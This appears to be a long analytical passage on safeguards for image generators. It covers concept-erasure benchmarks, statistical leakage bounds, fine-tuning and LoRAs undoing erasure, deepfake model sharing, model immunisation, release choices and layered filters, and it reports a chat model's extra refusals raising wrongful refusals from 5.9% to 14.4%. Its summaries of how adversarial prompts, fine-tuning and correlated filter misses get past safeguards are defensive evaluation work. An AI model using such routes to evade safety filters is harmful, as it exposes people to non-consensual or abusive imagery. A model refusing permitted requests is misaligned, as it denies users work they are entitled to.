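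In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations for focusing on the target concept and image quality while neglecting wider effects. How much a neighbouring concept should change depends partly on the specification. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and vice versa, but consider that degree of control beyond current methods. A tester can at least report how the erasure affected Munch's style, so that the customer can decide whether the loss is acceptable.

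### Comparing methods under the same conditions

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that runs twelve published techniques through nine measurements, nearly all on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 model, to make results comparable across papers. Five techniques fine-tune the model, two calculate new weights, and five intervene during generation. Four of the measurements count failures, one on the indirect prompts of the I2P collection and three under adversarial search. Three assess picture quality and agreement with the prompt, and two assess how well the model keeps other concepts.

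The paper does not rank the techniques. It refers readers to a public leaderboard for nudity and summarises the results as "significant accuracy-quality trade-offs", which suggests that no technique leads on all nine measurements. Any single ranking would depend on how much weight the reader gives each measurement. A developer removing nudity from a children's drawing app might accept worse pictures of people, while one removing a single cartoon character probably would not.

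The common set-up makes the scores much easier to compare but also limits what they cover. All four failure measurements use text prompts, so a technique could do well on them and still fail when given a masked or half-finished picture. The program's developers plan to add newer versions of Stable Diffusion and concepts beyond nudity and violence.

### A statistical guarantee

Since the result of an attack depends on the search budget, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante propose calculating an upper limit on residual leakage, the prohibited content that a model still produces after erasure. Their procedure has five steps:

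1. Encode 600 test prompts about the concept as text vectors.
2. Find the direction that best separates prompts about the concept from neutral prompts, and shift each vector along it by many random distances. This produces about 138,000 vectors.
3. Use a text classifier to check whether each shifted vector still expresses the concept. Call the share that does not $\hat p_{\text{text}}$.
4. Generate about 12,300 pictures from vectors that passed, and use an image classifier to find the share that shows the concept, $\hat p_{\text{image}}$.
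5. Measure the error rates of both classifiers, $\hat e_{\text{text}}$ and $\hat e_{\text{image}}$, on labelled examples.

The limit is the sum of these four numbers and a margin for sampling error:

$$B=\hat p_{\text{text}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_{\text{text}}+\hat e_{\text{image}}+0.04.$$

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that a rate measured on $n$ independent trials is more than $\epsilon$ below the true rate is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With the sample sizes used, the four margins add up to 0.04 at 99% overall confidence. Vectors that no longer express the concept provide no evidence about leakage, so the proof conservatively counts them all as failures.

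If the assumptions hold, the true leakage rate is at most $B$ with 99% confidence, but this rate is an average over randomly shifted vectors near the 600 prompts, along one direction. The paper describes the bound as holding uniformly over the whole neighbourhood of the concept, which is stronger than what the theorem proves, because a few vectors could fail every time while the average stayed low. The guarantee also doesn't extend to prompts in other directions, and it assumes the classifiers make errors on the erased model's output as often as they did on the labelled examples. The independence assumption is reasonable for random shifts of these 600 prompts, but less so for prompts that nobody sampled.

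Mansi and colleagues applied the method to two fast Stable Diffusion models, six erasure methods and three categories: ten artistic styles, three kinds of harmful content and ten celebrities. In 32 of the 36 combinations, the bound was higher than the success rate of every attack. On average, it exceeded the attacks' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, and that of the strongest attack in each combination by about 11 points. The largest gap was for the erasure method SSD on celebrities, where the bound was 65% and the strongest attack succeeded 13% of the time.

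They interpret these gaps as leakage that the attacks missed. That interpretation goes too far, because an upper limit is supposed to be higher than the truth, and their own example shows by how much. For violence on an unedited model, the terms were

$$0.268+0.158+0.134+0.137+0.04=0.737.$$

The image classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the pictures. Most of the 73.7% comes from classifier errors and from vectors that no longer represented the concept. These cases may include some leakage, but they don't show that there was any. The experiment with larger search budgets is much better evidence that attack tests underestimate leakage.

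Some of the published bounds are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The classifier accuracies reported for SD-Turbo imply errors of about 0.06 and 0.07. Together with the margin, these add up to 0.17 before counting any leakage. Yet the bounds for UCE on that model are about 0.05 for styles and celebrities. The classifiers may have been far more accurate on those concepts, or the published figures may leave out some terms.

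In the other four combinations, at least one attack did better than the bound. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers a different set of inputs. Mansi and colleagues note that many of the successful prompts were nearly meaningless and call them unrealistic. Someone who wants the prohibited picture has no reason to care whether the prompt makes sense, though such prompts might be unrealistic for an ordinary user.

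### When the judge is wrong

Most of these failure rates depend on a classifier that makes mistakes of its own. Let $p$ be the true share of prohibited pictures, $s$ the share of them that the classifier recognises, and $f$ the share of permitted pictures that it wrongly flags. The measured rate $m$ is then

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a classifier flags 40 of 1,000 pictures and is known to miss 20% of prohibited ones. If it raises no false alarms, the true rate of prohibited pictures is $0.04/0.8$, or 5%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of permitted pictures, the true rate is $0.03/0.79$, or about 3.8%. Misses and false alarms can partly cancel out, so a tester needs to know both error rates.

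A classifier's miss rate can change after erasure. Komaei Koma and colleagues counted nudity with two classifiers and also had five people label 2,000 pictures per method. The people labeled pictures from 100 prompts, while the classifiers were run on pictures from 200, so small differences between the human and classifier results mean little.

| Model | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
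| Original model | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

If the human raters were right and NudeNet raised no false alarms, it recognised 75% of the original model's nude pictures but apparently only about 22% of ESD's. This may be because the nudity that survives erasure is partial or blurred, and so harder to detect. Correcting NudeNet's 5.3% rate for ESD with the original model's figure would give $5.3\%/0.75$, or about 7%, while the raters counted 24%. Testers should therefore measure the miss rate on pictures from the erased model.

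Classifier counts can be less reliable when the same classifier is used for training and testing. Komaei Koma and colleagues used NudeNet to guide their training remedy. By NudeNet's count, the remedy reduced RECELER's failures by 59%, but by the human count the reduction was only 34%. For ESD, the reductions were 56% by NudeNet's count and 89% by the human count. The remedy helped in every case, but NudeNet's figures did not reliably show how much nudity people would see.

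### A checklist for erasure claims

These questions apply to research papers and to vendors who say that they have removed something from a model:

- **Is the concept gone from the model, or does something block requests for it?** A vendor may say "removed" when a filter refuses the word. Ask for results from the model with all filters switched off.
- **Which model did they test?** The model, sampler and other settings should match those in use.
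- **How often did the original model produce the content on the same prompts?** A final rate of 1% means much more if the rate was 90% before erasure than if it was 3%.
- **Did the prompts include indirect requests that the developer had not used in training?**
- **How many prompts and seeds were there?** Apply the rule of three to any result of zero failures.
- **Can users supply anything besides text?** If the product accepts photographs, the tests should include photographs.
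- **How long did the adversarial search run, and what access did it have?** A success rate without a budget is impossible to interpret.
- **Who or what judged the pictures?** Look for a classifier that played no part in training, and for human labels on a sample of the erased model's own pictures, including those that the classifier passed.
- **What happened to similar concepts?** General quality scores do not answer this.
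- **If there is a guarantee, which inputs does it cover?** Check whether it limits the average or the worst case, and how much of the limit comes from measured failures.

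## Deciding whether to release the weights

A model that passes all of these checks when its developer finishes it can fail them a week later because someone else has modified it. Whether others can modify it depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the weights.

A provider that hosts its model can correct mistakes after launch by tightening a filter, closing an account or replacing the model. Once the weights are public, none of these measures affects other people's copies. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use filters, needs no account with the provider, and can keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn. For example, Runway took down the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that months later the model still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models.

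Further training can also weaken the safeguards in the weights themselves.

### Erased concepts can return

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept erasure survives fine-tuning by someone who isn't trying to undo it. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The targets were 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, cars, ships, birds, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each model on other subjects of the same general kind. For example, after erasing the 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities.

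The table shows how often automated judges found the erased content before and after this fine-tuning, for five of the methods on version 1.4.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
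| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

EraseDiff removed the three objects almost perfectly, but harmless fine-tuning brought them back almost completely. The Iron Man results are less precise, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 pictures per model.

Results for UCE, the method that calculates new weights directly, hardly changed. For unsafe content this means little, because UCE had left most of it in place. Its celebrity result is more impressive but hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' test on the same base model, in which 59% of pictures of 100 erased celebrities were still recognisable. The two teams probably used different settings. A developer therefore can't assume that UCE will erase a long list of names thoroughly and durably.

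Both sets of pictures show celebrities, so the paper overstates the difference when it calls the fine-tuning pictures "seemingly unrelated". The celebrity results don't show that training on pictures of furniture would bring back an actor's face. The test is still realistic for some uses, since a business adapting a model for portraits would train it on faces.

Fine-tuned models sometimes produced an erased object that the user hadn't requested. For example, a prompt for an airplane could produce a car, even though the developer had erased cars from the model. This happened with four of the seven methods, including UCE, in at least one of the object tests. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the failure rate on ordinary requests as well as prohibited ones.

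Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified, linear model to explain why an erased concept can return after fine-tuning. Erasure removes the concept from certain directions in the space of weights, and fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever directions reduce the error on the new pictures. If the two sets of directions overlap, fine-tuning restores some of the concept. A small push on the weights can have a large effect where the error surface is nearly flat, because moving the weights there barely changes the error.

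They conclude that any overlap makes some return of the erased concept inevitable, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. It gives a lower limit on the return proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the erased directions. If even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap with the erased directions, $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no return, even if other directions do overlap. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, although they cover only older models.

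*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that further training can reverse fine-tuning-based erasure, and it proposes a replacement that it reports is more robust. A developer that never publishes its weights has the same problem on a smaller scale, so it should repeat its erasure tests after every update, including those unrelated to safety.

### Small files that add a person

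Most people who adapt an image model don't retrain all of it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 $B$ and an 8 by 1,000 $A$ contain only 16,000 in total. The creator can share $A$ and $B$ as a small file, also called a LoRA, and anyone who has the base model can load it. Most LoRAs are harmless and add, for example, a drawing style. But a LoRA of a real person supplies her likeness, so erasing her name from the base model before release gives no lasting protection.

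Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how many such files people share. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures and relied on names, tags and descriptions. By December 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, listed 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", 80% of them LoRAs. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

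The researchers labelled by hand the subjects of about 2,080 deepfake models based on Stable Diffusion or Black Forest Labs' Flux models, and found that 96% depicted women. Not all of the people depicted on Civitai were famous. More than 1,000 "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and at least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The study can't show how many people used these files to make intimate pictures. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because one downloaded file can be used to make many pictures or none.

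Uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first Flux model. In December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai depicted identifiable people. The timing suggests that a better open model increased the supply of deepfake models, although uploads had been rising since 2022.

### What the sharing sites have changed

At the time of the study, Civitai's rules covered pictures posted on the site and did not clearly prohibit models that could make sexual pictures elsewhere. In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site was under pressure from payment processors and that the site cited new rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced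 "temporary" restrictions under the same financial pressure.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban still made the files harder to find for people who didn't know where to look, but it couldn't remove copies that others had already downloaded.

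Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it shows. When a journalist asked about the copied models, a spokeswoman invited people to report such content and said staff were always working to identify it. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, she did not answer a further question about whether the company was proactively looking for it.

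A year later, the non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where visitors can run other people's models in a browser. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes sending one plainly worded request, with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, to nine of the most popular image-editing tools. Seven returned an undressed version. Only 3% of the Spaces in the audit had any output moderation, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The sample of nine is small, and Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the full report, note that they excluded private Spaces and relied partly on a language model to judge results. Still, the 3% figure is direct evidence that people who deploy these models usually leave the outside filters off.

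On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face to ask what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). On 5 August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. Sites could use a similar program to screen tools before listing them. Because it tests what a tool does, it would also catch those uploaded under innocent names and tags.

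### Models that resist retraining

Some researchers try to make the weights themselves resist harmful fine-tuning. Zheng and Yeh called this model immunisation in *IMMA* (2023). The developer changes the weights before release so that later training on a chosen concept goes badly. In a simplified form, with a term for preserving permitted content, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta,\phi^*)-\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\big],\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}L_{\text{harm}}(\theta,\phi).$$

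$\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\phi$ for the changes that someone else makes by fine-tuning. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error on pictures of the prohibited concept, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is its error on permitted pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how much $L_{\text{keep}}$ counts. The expression on the right describes an imagined attacker who makes $L_{\text{harm}}$ as small as possible. The developer looks for released weights that keep $L_{\text{harm}}$ high even after this attack. In practice, the developer can only simulate the attacker with limited training.

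Zheng and Yeh compared models with and without immunisation after a fixed number of fine-tuning steps and found that the immunised ones were harder to adapt. This measures delay, and an immunised model may catch up with more training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) makes the idea of delay precise for linear models. The condition number,

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

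is the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature of the error surface. When $\kappa$ is large, simple gradient descent makes slow progress, because a step small enough for the steep directions hardly moves the weights in the gentle ones. In the worst case, each step leaves a share $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ of the remaining distance to the best solution. Getting within 1% of the starting distance takes about 23 steps at $\kappa=10$ and about 2,300 at $\kappa=1{,}000$. Immunisation tries to raise $\kappa$ for the harmful task while keeping it low for permitted ones.

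Whether this is possible for a linear model depends on the angle between the main directions of the harmful data and those of the original training data. If they coincide, slowing training on the harmful task also slows training on the permitted ones. This is presumably a serious obstacle for content like CSAM, because most of its components are permitted on their own. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds that a large $\kappa$ is not enough, since the error can still fall quickly if the error surface is steep at the released weights. The paper, which mainly studies language models, therefore also tries to place the model in a flat region.

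Other work has broadened the method for image generators. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) protects against several concepts at once and reports better results than two methods adapted from *IMMA*. *GIFT* (2025) argues that earlier defences either damage the model or fail under adversarial fine-tuning, and tests its own defence on objects, artistic styles and sexual content.

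*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four immunisation methods on image generators and classifiers, and also ran tests on language models. In many cases, a protected model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one. One of the four methods, CLAMP, was designed to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. The image-generation tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, so the methods may perform differently on current models. A developer would need to show that immunisation works on its own model before relying on it, and the results on the older model give little reason to expect that it will.

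### What Black Forest Labs does before release

Black Forest Labs has published more detail than most developers about how it prepares an open model. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtering nudity, pornography and known CSAM from the training data, then fine-tuning the model in several rounds to suppress intimate and abusive content. The company joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, in March 2025. According to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), membership gives the company access to the charity's specialised tools.

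Before releasing its five FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and human labellers judged the results. The prompts included indirect requests and attempts to build prohibited content from permitted parts. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that the final models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models.

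These tests are much better evidence than a general statement about responsible release, because an outside firm, Cinder, ran them on text and image inputs and compared competing models. But the published figures are relative. A 98% reduction leaves 1 in 50 of the original failures and a 77% reduction leaves almost 1 in 4, so without the original failure rate a reader can't calculate how often the released models fail. The developer also used the tests to refine its models, so the final results may be too favourable unless Cinder withheld some prompts.

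The larger gap, which the company acknowledges, is that the evaluation did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs after release. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models. That may be true, but the FLUX.2 tests provide no evidence for it.

The company also says that standard moderation can remove nearly all the remaining failures, but this depends on whoever deploys the model applying it. The company's most capable open models have a licence that requires filters, while two of the smallest have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not. NVIDIA's page for one of these two, *flux.2-klein-4b*, advises users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls.

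Outsiders can test the weights but can do little to check how Black Forest Labs filtered the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) says the company filters for harmful and illegal content but describes its data only in broad categories. According to a summary by Black Forest Labs (2026), a newer model, FLUX 3, has been on the EU market since 16 July 2026. The FLUX.2 results may not apply to it.

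### Open, gated or hosted

Almost everything in the last two sections depends on open weights. Researchers could compare erasure methods, feed models half-finished pictures and measure what fine-tuning brings back because they had Stable Diffusion on their own computers. With a hosted service, they would have seen only the combined effect of the model and its filters. Open weights also let people edit private photographs without sending them to a company, and let small businesses build products without depending on a competitor. Black Forest Labs argues that open weights help competition and innovation, and says its founders' open models have more than 400 million downloads.

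The main argument for withholding the weights is that release can't be undone. A provider that discovers a failure in a hosted model can fix it for everyone, but a publisher can't fix copies that people have already downloaded or stop them from exploiting the failure. The people harmed often don't use the model, so they gain nothing from the freedom to modify it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much one more release adds to misuse. Capable open models already exist, and people who want prohibited pictures can choose the least protected one, so withholding a well-filtered model may prevent little misuse. This argument is weaker for a model that is clearly better than existing ones, because quality and ease of adaptation also attract misuse, as the growth in Flux LoRAs suggests. A developer who uses this argument should therefore compare the new model with existing ones both before and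 after fine-tuning.

A middle option is to gate the download. To get FLUX.2 [dev], a user must log in, share contact details and accept a licence and use policy, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*. This discourages casual misuse and may help the company enforce its licence, but it doesn't control what people do with the files afterwards.

| | Hosted only | Gated download | Unrestricted download |
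|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the model | Nobody outside the provider, although customers can use it | People who accept the terms, and anyone to whom they pass a copy | Anyone |
| Who controls the filters | The provider | The user, although the licence may require filters | The user |
| Correcting a failure | One update covers all customers | A new version, while old copies remain in use | The same |
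| Independent tests of the weights | Only with the provider's permission | Possible | Possible |
| Private prompts and photographs | Go to the provider | Can stay on the user's computer | Can stay on the user's computer |

A provider can also release a model in stages, by hosting it first, then giving selected researchers the weights, and publishing them only if the results are good enough. Hosting reveals many failures while the provider can still correct them, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning would bring back. The researchers therefore need permission and enough computing power to retrain the model properly. The provider could then publish two failure rates, one for the model as released and one after a stated amount of further training.

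## Filters and refusals around a hosted service

Many of the safeguards in a commercial generator sit outside the image model. A provider that hosts its model can check the account, the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture, and stop the request at any of these points. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), so software has to do nearly all of this checking.

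### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman at an office party and types "put her on a beach, dressed for the weather". The user may be the woman herself, or a colleague who wants a picture of her with few clothes on.

The service first checks the user's account, where it can use the user's age, if known, and any earlier refusals or bans. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a minimum age of 13 and extra protections for users the company believes are under 18. These checks add almost nothing to the cost of a picture, but they require personal data and sometimes get ages wrong. They also don't show what a user intends to do with a particular photograph.

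A text classifier then assigns the prompt to a category. This costs little, even for small companies. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that accepts text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category of harm. The phrase "dressed for the weather" would probably pass. A prompt classifier can't check the picture the model will draw, and if it receives only the latest message, it also misses anything the user set up earlier in the chat.

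In a chat product, a language model handles the whole conversation and decides whether to call the image generator. It can refuse, ask a question or rewrite the prompt, for example by specifying that the person pictured wears a summer dress. Having the whole conversation as context helps it judge requests spread over several messages. The drawbacks are more refusals of permitted requests and, after rewriting, pictures that differ from what the user asked for. The order of the checks varies between systems. In OpenAI's 2025 system, the prompt classifiers ran only after the chat model had called the image tool.

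The service also has to check the photograph separately. A classifier can estimate whether it shows a child and whether it is already sexual. The party photograph passes both checks because it is an ordinary picture of a clothed adult. The prompt is also harmless by itself, so the service has to evaluate the two together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists analyzing uploaded images and prompts together, to find malicious edits, among its safeguards.

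Then the model generates the picture, which Mediasat reports takes about six seconds even at the fastest setting of OpenAI's newest model. An output classifier checks the picture itself, so it can catch nudity that came from an innocent prompt or from wording that the earlier checks misjudged. It has to run on every picture, and when it blocks one, the provider has already paid to generate it and the user has already waited, so stopping prohibited requests earlier saves money. New formats require more checking. Images 2.6 can make an animated GIF from a sheet of consecutive frames, and a check that covered only the first frame would miss prohibited content in the others.

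Hash matching needs the least computing of any image check, but it finds only known material. OpenAI runs it on every upload, rejects confirmed matches, reports them to NCMEC, the US clearing house for these reports, and bans the account. A newly generated picture isn't on any list of known images, so the service also needs a classifier for new CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and finds that most platforms that disclose their supplier use Thorn's or Google's. A type of picture that one of these products misses may therefore get through on many services. The article adds that suppliers have little incentive to publish rigorous performance figures. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's technical documents, now includes a model card for its own CSAM classifier.

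### Photographs of real people

The service's filters cannot establish whether a person in a photograph agreed to have it edited, because the picture doesn't show consent. A swimsuit prompt that exposes nobody when the woman is invented can humiliate a colleague when it is applied to her photograph. The provider therefore needs stricter rules for edits than for pictures made from text alone.

Lists of protected names don't help private individuals much. OpenAI lets public figures opt out of having the generator depict them, which works if the service can recognise the name or the face. To offer private individuals the same protection, it would have to store their faces and compare every upload with them, and many people would object to that. Banning all edits that remove clothing from uploaded photographs wouldn't require storing faces.

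OpenAI chose an even broader rule for children in 2025. At launch it allowed no edits to photorealistic pictures of children, although users could still generate realistic children from text, subject to its other policies. A classifier enforced the rule by sorting uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. The classifier recognised 97% of these and missed about 33. When it labelled a picture as a child, it was right 80% of the time, which implies roughly 270 false alarms. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children.

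More than a quarter of the test images showed children. Ordinary uploads may include fewer, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be false. If only 5% of uploads showed children and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of its "child" labels would be wrong. In the test, the classifier failed to label 22% of adults in realistic images as adults, and the service would refuse to edit photographs of any adults it mistook for children.

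The newer cards contain little about edits. The Images 2.5 card puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the same category as religious satire and jailbreak attempts. It gives no separate failure rate for uploaded photographs, although OpenAI warns that the model's greater realism could make sexual deepfakes more convincing.

### OpenAI's figures

In 2025, OpenAI reported the share of cases in which the system produced nothing prohibited and the share of allowed requests that it did not refuse, for each of three test sets. OpenAI measured both with only the prompt and output filters running, and again with the chat model's refusals added.

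| Test set | Nothing prohibited, filters only | Nothing prohibited, with chat refusals | Allowed requests served, filters only | Allowed requests served, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Outside testers wrote the conversations in the first set, but OpenAI turned them into an automated test and ran it itself. On that set, the chat model's refusals cut prohibited outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Almost anyone would accept that trade to block CSAM, but few would accept it to block cartoon violence.

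The system was least reliable at preventing prohibited outputs on the prompts meant to resemble real use, where 6.8% of cases still failed with every safeguard on. OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories, so the figure is not the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules. The table also omits how many of the prompts asked for something prohibited, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate on prohibited requests.

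OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the next major version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, reports results for each layer separately. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, had an automated grader judge each result ten times, and then checked which of the prohibited pictures each layer would have caught. In "thinking mode," the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
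|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged prohibited | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Standard mode and thinking mode have almost the same failure rate, but for different reasons. In standard mode the model draws many prohibited pictures, and the filters catch nearly all of them. In thinking mode it draws far fewer, because OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into harmless pictures. The filters miss a larger share of the prohibited pictures it still draws, perhaps because the obvious cases are already gone. Comparing only the filters' detection rates would therefore make thinking mode wrongly appear much less safe.

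All of these percentages depend on the grader. If it misses some of the same prohibited pictures as the filters, those pictures are left out of the 685 and the detection rate comes out too high. The card reports no comparison of the grader with human judges, which would have been worth making given how many nude pictures NudeNet missed in Komaei Koma and colleagues' study of erased models.

OpenAI's Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. Prohibited pictures would have reached the user for 1.09% of adversarial prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences is statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 was 0.87% in its own card five months earlier. The test or the safeguards must have changed in between, so figures from different cards can't be used to measure progress.

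Some of the results by category rest on very few pictures. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean a drop from four pictures to one, and Sunburst's true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. For extremism, the card reports 0.00%, but the extremism percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, so the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

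Sunburst produced a harmless picture for only 10% of the prompts in the sexual category, and the safeguards blocked 89%. For hateful content, it produced a harmless picture for 88% of the prompts. Protection against sexual images therefore depends much more on the filters than protection against hateful ones, and running the same model without filters would give very different results.

Neither 2026 card reports how many allowed requests the service fulfilled. A service that refused everything would get a perfect score on their tests, so the cards don't show whether OpenAI achieved its low failure rates partly by refusing more. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6 with its own card, so the 2.5 figures describe an earlier version.

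### Google's cards

Google publishes much less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) list safety work that includes automated and human evaluations, red-teaming by specialists, and reviews by evaluators outside the development team. Both mention "safety filtering" but don't give the share of prohibited outputs that the filters block or the share of allowed requests that they let through. The same cards rate picture quality against competing models on more than a dozen measures, with margins of error.

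The 3.1 Flash Image card refers readers to the card of its base model for further safety details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives figures for text answers, but only as changes from an earlier model, such as 3.1 points on text safety. A three-point change could mean a fall from 4% to 1% or from 40% to 37%. Google's filters may be as good as OpenAI's or better, but the cards don't provide enough data to compare them.

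### When filters miss the same things

Providers like to describe their safeguards as layers, which suggests that each one catches what the others miss. With three filters that each miss 5% of prohibited requests, and errors that are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.05\times0.05\times0.05 = 0.0125\%.$$

Filters often have trouble with the same requests, such as those in a rare language or with an unusual drawing style. Suppose that the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, and that the third misses 80% of what remains. Then

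$$0.05\times0.5\times0.8 = 2\%,$$

which is 160 times as much. Out of 10,000 prohibited requests, about one gets through in the independent case and 200 in the dependent one. A provider that multiplies its filters' separate miss rates can thus be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred without having mismeasured any of them.

In OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, the errors of the prompt check and the image check were fairly close to independent, presumably because one check works on words and the other on pictures. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the prohibited pictures and the image check missed 12.7%. If the errors were independent, both checks would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures. They both missed 27, which is weak evidence that they tend to miss the same pictures. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58.

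The result may not hold for a user who deliberately looks for requests on which every layer fails. A third filter of the same kind may also achieve less than the second did. In both 2026 systems, OpenAI uses one safety reasoning model to check the image generator's inputs and its output, so if that model misapplies a policy, it may make the same mistake in both checks.

### Over-refusal

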